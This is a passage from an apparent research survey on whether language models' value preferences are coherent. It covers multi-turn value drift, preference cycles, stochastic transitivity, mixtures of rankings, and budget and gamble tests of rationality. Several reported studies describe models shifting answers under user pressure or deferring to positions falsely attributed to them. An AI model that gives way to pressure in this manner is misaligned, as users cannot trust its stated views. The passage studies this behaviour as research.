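(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56,

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule required. In this example, a drop of that size would leave 27% confidence in b, and the model would switch. Supporting advice had almost exactly the effect it should have had. A model can therefore look stubborn or easily led depending on whether anyone has contradicted it.

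These were questions of fact, and the numbers may not apply to judgments about honesty and kindness. But Wang and Koch found a related effect with moral dilemmas. They invented an earlier position and attributed it to the model, the user or another AI. The position generally influenced the models more when it was presented as their own, even though they had never taken it. A model may therefore keep following a ranking that someone else put in its context.

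Agreement across turns is weak evidence of a stable preference, because the model may be repeating an answer it can see in the transcript. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of recommending the full truth about a friend's failing project and a 0.4 probability of recommending encouragement. Two answers in fresh contexts will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the model always repeats its first answer when that answer is visible, every conversation will look consistent, but four in ten will favour encouragement throughout. Two users could therefore come away confident in opposite beliefs about the model's view. Hiding the earlier answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, is a simple way to find out how much of the agreement comes from the preference rather than the transcript.

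### Drift when nobody objects

Values can also shift gradually without any challenge. Liscio and colleagues followed three open models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, through ten-turn conversations in which another model played the user. The conversations turned on one of two trade-offs: self-direction (thinking and acting independently) against security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it is expressing each value. At each turn they subtracted one score from the other, and they defined net drift as

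A₁₀ − A₁,

where A₁ and A₁₀ are the differences at the first and last turns. The scores are standardised, so a drift of 1 is one standard deviation in the probe's training data.

When neither side was instructed to favour a value, Qwen3-14B drifted by 0.97 towards universalism and by 0.87 towards security. Llama-3.1-70B drifted by 0.50 towards self-direction and hardly at all on the other trade-off. Despite its drift towards security, Qwen still favoured self-direction over the whole conversation, strongly in the first turn and more mildly afterwards.

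When the simulated user pushed for one value, the models tended to follow. A push for power changed which value came out ahead on average, but a push for security did not, because the models' initial lean towards self-direction was stronger. Liscio and colleagues also steered the model towards one value and the user towards the other. The value the model initially favoured came out ahead in 39 of 48 combinations. Even then, scores could change rapidly in ways the average did not show. In one condition, Qwen's score in favour of self-direction fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn.

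This design can distinguish conversations with user pressure from those without it, but it cannot show why the conversations without pressure drifted. In those conversations, the simulated user still said something new at each turn, and the model's own replies accumulated in the context. The probe also measures how strongly a model expresses a value, not which option it would pick, so a model could drift by a full standard deviation and still give the same answer to a forced choice at the start and end of the conversation.

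*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which the user doesn't argue with the model. In the first turn only, the researchers told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B to answer as someone who either strongly values or strongly rejects the welfare of people close to them. The models then answered 100 questions in random order, and the researchers repeated each run 50 times. They scored the answers from −10 to 10 by having another model rank them against texts with known scores. The answers moved gradually towards neutral under both instructions, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject the value.

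The questions came in random order, so no particular sequence explains the trend, and the absence of pushback rules out sycophancy. However, the researchers had assigned the value that faded. A model can stop expressing an assigned value without changing its own preferences, and the experiment does not show whether preferences it was not instructed to have would fade in the same way. The experiment also covers only one value.

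#### Whether drift keeps growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that a long conversation does not push a model further and further from where it began, at least when following instructions. In one task, three open models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers with fixed goals who were booking flights or exchanging goods. At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 gave to the next tokens, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

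The divergence levelled off instead of growing. To estimate the level, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise,

where D(t) is the divergence at turn t. The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B this gave a level of 20.4, which fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal partway through. For LLaMA-3.1-70B the level rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

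Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back after it has strayed, but their fit gives little support for such a force. If the divergence were just random scatter around a fixed level, b would be −1, because a turn with unusually high divergence is normally followed by a more ordinary one. Four of their six estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.25. Their finding that drift did not accumulate over these fairly short conversations still holds.

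Reminders helped more clearly in the customer task. They lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%, and raised another model's rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. A second set of figures in the same paper shows larger reductions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear how far these results apply to value judgments, because the experiment measured departure from a stated goal, with GPT-4.1 as the standard. A model could depart from GPT-4.1's wording without changing its priorities.

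#### Drift or a poor start

An apparent change of values may also be a failure to express the intended values from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B play about 1,200 people whose backgrounds and values came from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. The simulated people discussed subjects such as the retirement age and remote work in nearly 4,000 conversations, and a summary of each conversation carried over into the next. Another model rated each simulated person's values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

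On the stricter of two criteria, only 44% of personas expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations with GPT-4o, 45% with Gemini and 32% with Gemma. Only 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4%, respectively, changed afterwards. Most of the mismatch between assigned and final values was therefore present from the start, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of the conversations. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing details such as age, religion and occupation raised GPT-4o's initial success rate to 71%, and its drift rate remained low at 3.7%.

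The low drift rates may be underestimates because Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. Personas took part in about six conversations on average, so the first two made up roughly a third of the history. Comparing them with the last two would have been more sensitive. The design also does not show whether the few personas that did change were responding to arguments, to pressure or to the summaries of their earlier conversations, and some of the changes may be errors by the rating model.

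These low rates are compatible with the drift that Liscio and colleagues measured, because a five-point rating of a persona's overall outlook misses the small changes in strength that a probe detects. In the 100-turn experiment, Kim and colleagues stated the value only once, which may be why it faded. The simulated people had a saved record of their values that carried over from one conversation to the next, and it may have kept their values stable by acting as a reminder.

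### Three comparisons in one conversation

None of the studies reviewed here has a model compare all three pairs of three options within one conversation. The multi-turn evidence is therefore mostly about reversals and changes in strength, not preference cycles.

Most of these studies could not have revealed a cycle, because neither two options nor scores on a single scale can form one. Wang and Koch placed two options at the ends of one scale, Kumaran and colleagues offered two latitudes, and Liscio and colleagues tracked the balance between two values at a time. Kim and colleagues mention that the comparisons behind their scores can contain small cycles, typically among texts that express a value about equally strongly. Their method gives such texts similar scores, so the cycles do not appear in the results. Those comparisons also judge which text better expresses a value rather than which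 value should take priority.

The result of a test with three options is hard to predict. A model's tendency to stick to its earlier answers could hide a cycle that would appear if each question were asked in a fresh context. But the experiments on commitment repeated the same question, so it is unclear whether this tendency extends to a new pair of options that the earlier answers bear on only indirectly. An objection from the user between the second and third questions could instead make a change of mind look like a cycle.

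A researcher could ask about all three pairs in one conversation and hide the earlier answers in half the runs, as Kumaran and colleagues did. The researcher would also have to vary the order of the questions, because only the first answer is given without an earlier choice to stay consistent with. If circular answers appeared mainly in the runs with hidden answers, the consistency that users see within a conversation would come more from the transcript than from the model's preferences.

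## Telling a cycle from random variation and from mixed rankings

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the friend's failing project in three separate conversations, one for each pair of responses. The model picks the full truth (A) over encouragement (B), encouragement over offering no opinion (C), and no opinion over the full truth. This is weak evidence of a preference cycle, because a model that answered at random would give circular answers a quarter of the time. Three two-way questions have eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are circular.

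A mild preference lowers that rate only a little. If the model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 80%, its choice probabilities fit the ranking A, B, C. Yet 17% of single rounds will be circular, because (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.17.

### Counting circular answers

The simplest test counts circular triples and compares the total with the number expected by chance. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Kendall and Smith introduced this count to check how reliable a human judge's comparisons were. Researchers now apply it to language models that judge which of two texts is better.

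In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to the same question. The share of circular triples was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well below the 25% expected from guessing. Even these rates may be too high. The researchers labelled a triple "not testable" when one answer had beaten both of the others and, judging by the label, left it out of the total. Such a triple cannot be circular, so excluding it would inflate the rate.

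Order effects probably account for some of these cycles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges compared summaries in both orders, and the researchers discarded every verdict that changed with the order. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were circular, and four of the eight test conditions had no cycles. However, the samples were small, and finding no cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter also tends to remove close comparisons, where a model has little besides the order on which to base its verdict. *Can LLMs Rank?* cites evidence that cycles are most common among items of similar quality, so the filter may have removed real cycles along with those caused by order.

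Hard value questions are close comparisons almost by definition. To study them, a researcher has to ask each question many times and look at the choice probabilities.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

P(A,B) is the probability that the model picks A over B. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one-half, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least one-half, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

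| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Satisfied | Violated |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Violated | Violated |

Only the last row contains a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time. In the middle row, the ranking A, B, C still describes the model's majority choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) states the general result that weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when majority preferences are transitive.

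The strong requirement comes from assuming that the same kind of random noise affects every option's score. In the two standard models of paired comparison, the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, each option has a fixed score, and the chooser compares the scores after noise has been added. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A should beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) confirms that both models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

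The requirement can fail when a model's scores vary more for some options than for others. Suppose a model always gives the truth (A) a score of 3 and encouragement (B) a score of 2, but gives silence (C) a 4 in 30% of cases and a 0 in the rest. It then picks A over B every time, and picks each of them over C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick A over C every time. The majority choices still form no cycle, and they give the same ranking as the average scores (3, 2 and 1.2). A violation therefore does not prove that a model has cyclic preferences.

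Unequal noise can even produce a majority cycle. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that weak stochastic transitivity holds when the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, and uses dice to show how it can fail otherwise. For example, one die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a second has 1, 6 and 8, and a third has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Yet every throw of all three dice gives an ordinary ranking from highest to lowest.

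Small samples can also hide a real cycle or produce a false one. Suppose the true rates for A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.6, and the researcher collects 20 answers per pair. All three majorities will match the true preferences in only 43% of such experiments. A model with no preference, choosing each option half the time, will show a majority cycle in one direction or the other in 14% of them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that tests of transitivity usually assume it holds and look for strong evidence against it. A small experiment that finds no violation has therefore not shown that the preferences are transitive. The paper proposes a test that starts from the opposite assumption.

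### What a mixture of rankings allows

Variable answers can also come from a mixture of rankings. Each time the model faces a question, it in effect picks one of several transitive rankings at random and answers from it, so no single ranking describes all its answers.

For three options, a simple sum shows whether this is possible. Take the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any transitive ranking makes either one or two of them true. The ranking A, B, C makes the first two true, and C, B, A makes only the third true. If all three were true there would be a cycle, and if all three were false there would be a cycle in the other direction. Averaging over any mixture of rankings therefore gives

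1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

For three options, some mixture of rankings can produce any choice probabilities within these limits. If the three rates are equal, they can be at most two-thirds.

In Goldstein's example, the majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. The table lists each ranking from best to worst.

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
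|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each of the three steps in the cycle wins 60% of the time, so the win rates sum to 1.8. A mixture of transitive rankings could produce that sum, but not the sum of 2.7 that would result if each step won 90% of the time.

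If "prefers" means "picks more often than not", the model in the table has a preference cycle. The cycle can arise from a mixture of rankings even though none of them is circular. Goldstein uses the example in a wider argument that language models cannot be fully rational agents.

The example also shows why a researcher should not rely on answers at temperature zero. At that setting the model always picks the option that has a probability of 0.6, so it gives the same circular answers every time. The observed rates then sum to 3, which looks like a firm cycle. The token probabilities, or repeated answers at a temperature of 1, would show how weak each preference is.

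The arithmetic is the same as in the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If ten voters held the rankings in the table, four holding the first and two holding each of the others, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by six votes to four. The majority preferences would form a cycle even though each voter's ranking was consistent. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that such cycles are very common when the alternatives are nearly equal. In an election, one can look at the individual ballots, but one can only infer a language model's separate rankings from its choice probabilities, and several different mixtures of rankings can produce the same probabilities.

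### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested both explanations on the same choices. The choices involved seven kinds of wrongdoing: violations of authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each combination of six severity levels and two orders made one set of choices, for 12 sets per model and 60 in total.

A set of choice probabilities weakly fitted one ranking if it satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and firmly fitted it if the model also followed that ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. A set fitted a mixture of rankings if some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles reproduced all 21 choice probabilities.

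| Model | One ranking, weakly | One ranking, firmly | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable, but 36 of 60 is far more than random choices would produce. Only 0.24% of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of winners over seven options are transitive.

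Most of the sets that failed the weak test failed by a small margin. Each set of seven options contains 35 triples, and one circular triple is enough to fail the whole set. In the detailed results, 24 of the 60 sets (40%) were intransitive, but 15 of those contained only one circular triple. Across all 60 sets, 39 of the 2,100 triples were circular, or just under 2%.

The order of the options caused much of the instability. Changing the order alone altered the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, it also changed whether the choices passed the weak test. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels, DeepSeek at one, and the other three models at none.

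A few cycles remained when the order changed. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had the same circular triple in both orders at the second-highest severity level. It involved a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. If the results list each triple in order of wins, both models judged the interruption worse than the insult, the insult worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark worse than the interruption.

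This is the study's best candidate for a real preference cycle, because it appeared in models from two different companies and did not depend on which option came first. However, the result of the weak test depends only on whether each probability is above or below one-half, so the three choices could be near ties. The study also used a single wording and recorded only answers the models gave without reasoning first.

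The low score for mixtures also needs careful interpretation, because the test has almost no tolerance and a nearly perfect ranking can fail it. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks C over A 2% of the time. The three rates sum to 2.02, just over the limit of 2. One of Llama 4's sets firmly fitted a single ranking and still failed the mixture test. When every pair follows one ranking at least 90% of the time, no triple can exceed the limit by more than 0.1. At least some of the 47 failures were therefore small departures from an almost fixed ranking, not firm cycles.

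### How averaging can create or remove a cycle

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 appeared to have a transitive ranking. The same four models also passed the mixture test, and their averaged rankings all put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages even though it had failed on all 12 sets individually.

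This can happen because of how averaging affects the three-way sum. For a model that always picks the first option, the sum can be 3 in one order and 0 in the other. Both are outside the limits, but their average, 1.5, is well inside them. Averaging can therefore produce a pass on this test from two results that fail it. If the results from both orders already fit a mixture of rankings, their average will too.

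With weak stochastic transitivity, averaging can do damage in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of choices.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| Set 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

Suppose the first set came from questions about a doctor and the second from questions about a grieving relative. The model would have a stable ranking in each context, and the cycle would appear only when the researcher averaged across the two.

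The averaged moral ranking is also weak evidence that four models from different companies share a human-like moral hierarchy. It puts physical care first and loyalty last, as most participants did in an earlier study of people, but three of the four averaged rankings did not match the ranking from any separate set. The examples may have shaped the ranking too, because people had rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the disloyal acts at every level of severity.

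The same problem affects an earlier benchmark from this research group. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between simple gambles. One set ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The psychologist Amos Tversky used similar gambles in 1969 to look for cycles in people's choices. Such gambles can produce cycles because neighbouring ones differ so little in their odds that the prize may decide the choice, while the odds may decide between the two extremes.

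Researchers dispute whether people have such cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences was lacking.

Song and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well 60,000 choices from Llama models supported each transitive statistical model and an unrestricted one. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

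This is weaker evidence of transitivity than it looks, because the researchers combined the two orders before testing. Even a model that always picked the first gamble would have fitted a mixture well. The base models, which had no chat or instruction training, were consistently best described by a mixture. Choosing by position or at random would give the same result, so the benchmark does not show that they had stable preferences between gambles. The figure of 11 in 600 is also not directly comparable with the 47 failures in 60 on moral principles, because Bayes factors allow for sampling error and can be inconclusive.

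### Fitting several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues studied seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, on four tasks with 50 options each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked the public about unavoidable crashes. The researchers used four wordings, presented the options in both orders, and labeled them with randomly chosen letters.

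Their first test measured departures from strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the options by average win rate, took every triple A, B, C in that order, and calculated how far P(A,C) fell short:

shortfall = max(P(A,B), P(B,C)) − P(A,C), or zero if this is negative.

With rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the shortfall is 0.2. Sampling error produces some shortfall even when choices are well ordered. To allow for this, they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a single noisy ranking fitted to each model's data, and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with the one observed.

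The models' real answers showed larger shortfalls than the simulated ones, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. The excess varied greatly. It was almost zero (0.0002) for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations but 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, where P(A,C) fell short by an average of about nine percentage points more than expected from a single noisy ranking.

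Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices. But their test rules out only a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option. Unequal noise can cause a shortfall without a cycle, as in the example with the variable score for silence. They also found at least one clear majority cycle, however. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

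#### The fitted mixtures

They then fitted a mixture of up to five noisy rankings to each model's answers. Within each ranking, the probability of picking option i over option j was

α/2 + (1 − α) × e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the options' scores and α is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss. They summarised each fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally.

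To check that the extra rankings were not fitting noise, they left out some pairs and predicted the answers. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and it had little or no advantage on jokes and city populations.

On the Moral Machine, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The researchers allowed a maximum of five rankings, and their method was less accurate in simulations with five true rankings, so 4.89 is better read as "many" than as a precise count.

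Gemma 4's single ranking placed saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. Human participants' answers split into three rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, was similar to Gemma 4's. Another, with 26%, placed saving law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, above saving children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, was unrelated to Gemma 4's. The older Gemma 3 12B matched neither of the two main human rankings, and its overall ranking was almost uncorrelated with Gemma 4's (0.06).

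Comparing only overall rankings can therefore mislead. The overall rankings of DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B disagreed, but some of their component rankings agreed. Qwen 3.6 35B had a similar overall ranking to GPT-OSS 20B, even though some of their component rankings disagreed.

#### Plural values or confusion

Chawla and colleagues call this idea a "parliament of thoughts". Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and the researchers suggest that a model retains several of those outlooks and that different ones determine its answers at different times.

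Their results on factual tasks are a reason for caution. City populations have a correct order, yet describing the answers of four of the seven models took the equivalent of two or more rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the ranking with the most weight. The researchers call this structured confusion. The separate rankings on the Moral Machine could be partly confusion as well, since the fit alone cannot distinguish a second set of values from a persistent mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the components are real, and that noise shared between options could look like a mixture.

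Mixtures also leave some of the violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only a single ranking, yet the answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulations predicted. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excesses in the study, 0.077, but its effective number of rankings was 1.00, so the fit found no second ranking that could explain the inconsistency. Unequal noise is one possible cause.

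### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture, but Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often describe language models best. Both results can be right, because Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture could reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether it predicted answers better than a single noisy ranking.

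For example, suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. The three probabilities sum to 2.25, so these choices fail the exact test. The closest mixture of rankings gives each choice a probability of about 0.67, which is off by 0.08. A single noisy ranking of the Bradley–Terry kind can do no better than equal scores, which give each choice a probability of 0.5 and are off by 0.25. The mixture therefore describes the choices better, though not exactly.

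The studies also differed in what they pooled. Wasson and colleagues tested each severity level and order separately. Chawla and colleagues checked for violations under fixed wordings and orders, but fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across all of them. If a model has one stable ranking under one wording and another under a second, the pooled answers will look like a mixture even though the model doesn't answer randomly under either wording. Pooling can have a large effect. In Wasson and colleagues' study, averaging raised the share of passes on the mixture test from 13 in 60 to four in five.

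The two studies also tested different models. Wasson and colleagues read first-token probabilities from widely used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini, with reasoning switched off. Chawla and colleagues sampled written answers from smaller models, some of which reasoned first. The papers also use similar terms for different things. Chawla and colleagues reject what they call random utility models, meaning a single set of scores with equal noise, whereas Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for the mixture.

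A direct comparison would run both tests on the same models, with the wording and order held fixed and enough answers to allow for sampling error. This would be inexpensive for the friend's project. If 100 answers per pair gave rates of 0.75 around the cycle, the sum would be 2.25 with a standard error of about 0.075, more than three standard errors above the limit of 2. If the same result appeared in both orders, neither sampling noise nor a mixture of transitive rankings would plausibly explain it. Rates of 0.6 would give a sum of 1.8, which is below the limit, and more answers to the same three questions could not rule out a mixture.

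## Tests of coherence that use budgets, prices and gambles

A forced choice between two options shows only which one someone prefers. Economists' tests get more information from each answer. When someone divides a budget between two goods, they choose that division over every other one they could afford. A stated price shows how much more they value one option than another, and choices between gambles show how they weigh the value of an outcome against its likelihood. Most of these tests use money, so their results may not carry over to honesty and kindness.

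### Budgets

Suppose a chooser has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (1, 2) it takes x₁ = (2, 4), two units of the first good and four of the second. At prices (2, 1) it takes x₂ = (4, 2). On each occasion the chosen bundle costs the full 10, while the other bundle would have cost only 8.

If the chooser always wants more of both goods, these purchases contradict each other. On the first occasion it could have bought x₂ and had 2 left to spend on more of the goods, so it must prefer x₁ to x₂. By the same reasoning, the second purchase shows that it prefers x₂ to x₁.

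The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference extends this to any number of purchases. Let pₜ be the prices at purchase t, xₜ the bundle bought, and pₜ·xₛ the cost of bundle xₛ at those prices. Buying xₜ directly reveals a preference for it over xₛ if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ,

that is, if xₛ was affordable. Such preferences can also form chains. The axiom requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then

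pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

In words, xₜ must not have been cheaper than xₛ when the chooser bought xₛ. The test can therefore detect a cycle among three or more bundles even if the chooser never compares two bundles head-to-head.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains why economists favour this axiom. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem shows that a set of budget choices satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function accounts for all of them. Choices that satisfy it therefore cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data.

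Real choices nearly always contain some violations, so researchers measure their size with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They pretend that the chooser had only a fraction e of each budget, and count xₜ as preferred to xₛ only if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ.

The index is the largest e that removes every violation. In the example, the contradiction persists as long as 10e is greater than 8, so the index is 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets the difference between the index and 1 as the share of the budget that a chooser may be wasting through inconsistency, which is up to 20% here.

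The index can miss a violation when two bundles cost exactly the same. If x₂ had been 3⅓ units of each good, it would have cost 10 at both sets of prices. The purchases would still violate the axiom, but the slightest cut in e would remove the violation, so the index would be 1. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids the problem.

#### From GPT-3.5 to later models

Language models did well on this test early on. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average index exceeded 0.997 in every domain, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

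In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In the risk task, only one account, drawn at random, would pay out. In the sharing task, one account belonged to another person. The table gives the average index for risk, then for sharing.

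| Model | One round at a time | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

People's average scores range from 0.88 to 0.98 on comparable risk tasks and from 0.86 to 0.97 on sharing tasks. The two large models scored at or above the top of the human range however the researchers asked the questions, while the two small models' scores depended heavily on the format.

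Even the high scores need careful interpretation, because a model answering one round at a time could see all its previous answers. Wang and colleagues did not test how much of the consistency came from the transcript by running each round in a fresh context.

A model can also get a perfect score by following a simple rule. A model that put 50 points in each account every time would score 1, because that division maximises the product of the two payoffs. So would a model that always put everything into the account with the better exchange rate.

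A model with a high index can still have preferences that change. When Wang and colleagues assigned the models personas, such as an occupation or an age, the index did not change significantly in any test. In a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, personas changed the models' choices in 36% of tests. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialist personas such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with the axiom, so the finding that personas do not significantly change the index may not be general.

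#### Budgets for moral answers

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the method to moral questions. Models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm, and others concerned privacy, autonomy and risking harm to a few people to save many. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 combinations of answers, all of which met a constraint such as

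2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

where q₁ is its agreement with withholding the truth. Here one more point for q₁ costs two points elsewhere. A model could answer (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) or (2, 3, 3, 1, 1), for example, but could not agree strongly with everything. Other rounds made a different answer the expensive one, or put the price on disagreeing.

The 100 combinations were selected at random, so a model's preferred one might be missing. Seror therefore compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists, instead of requiring perfect consistency. Of 39 models available in October 2024, seven scored higher than at least 95% of the random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so there is some structure in the models' choices, but any one of the seven could have scored that high by chance. One of them was Llama 3.2 1B,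 a very small model that had answered 0 to all five questions when its answers were unrestricted.

The index was low, falling to 0.333 in one of the seven models that passed. This does not show that models are less consistent about morality than about money. Seror points out that the missing options push the index down. Picking one of 100 rows of digits without explanation is also an odd way to express a moral view, and several models chose "Option 1" throughout. A model could do badly on this test and still have firm opinions about moral questions such as lying to a friend.

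### Gambles

Expected utility theory values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Preferences between gambles fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

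Suppose a model prefers $5 for certain to a 10% chance of $100. If a coin toss decides whether it gets its choice or nothing, the independence axiom requires it to prefer a 50% chance of $5 to a 5% chance of $100.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on all four axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. Models that answered immediately did so badly that the researchers called using them in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded" and estimated preferences only for a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B.

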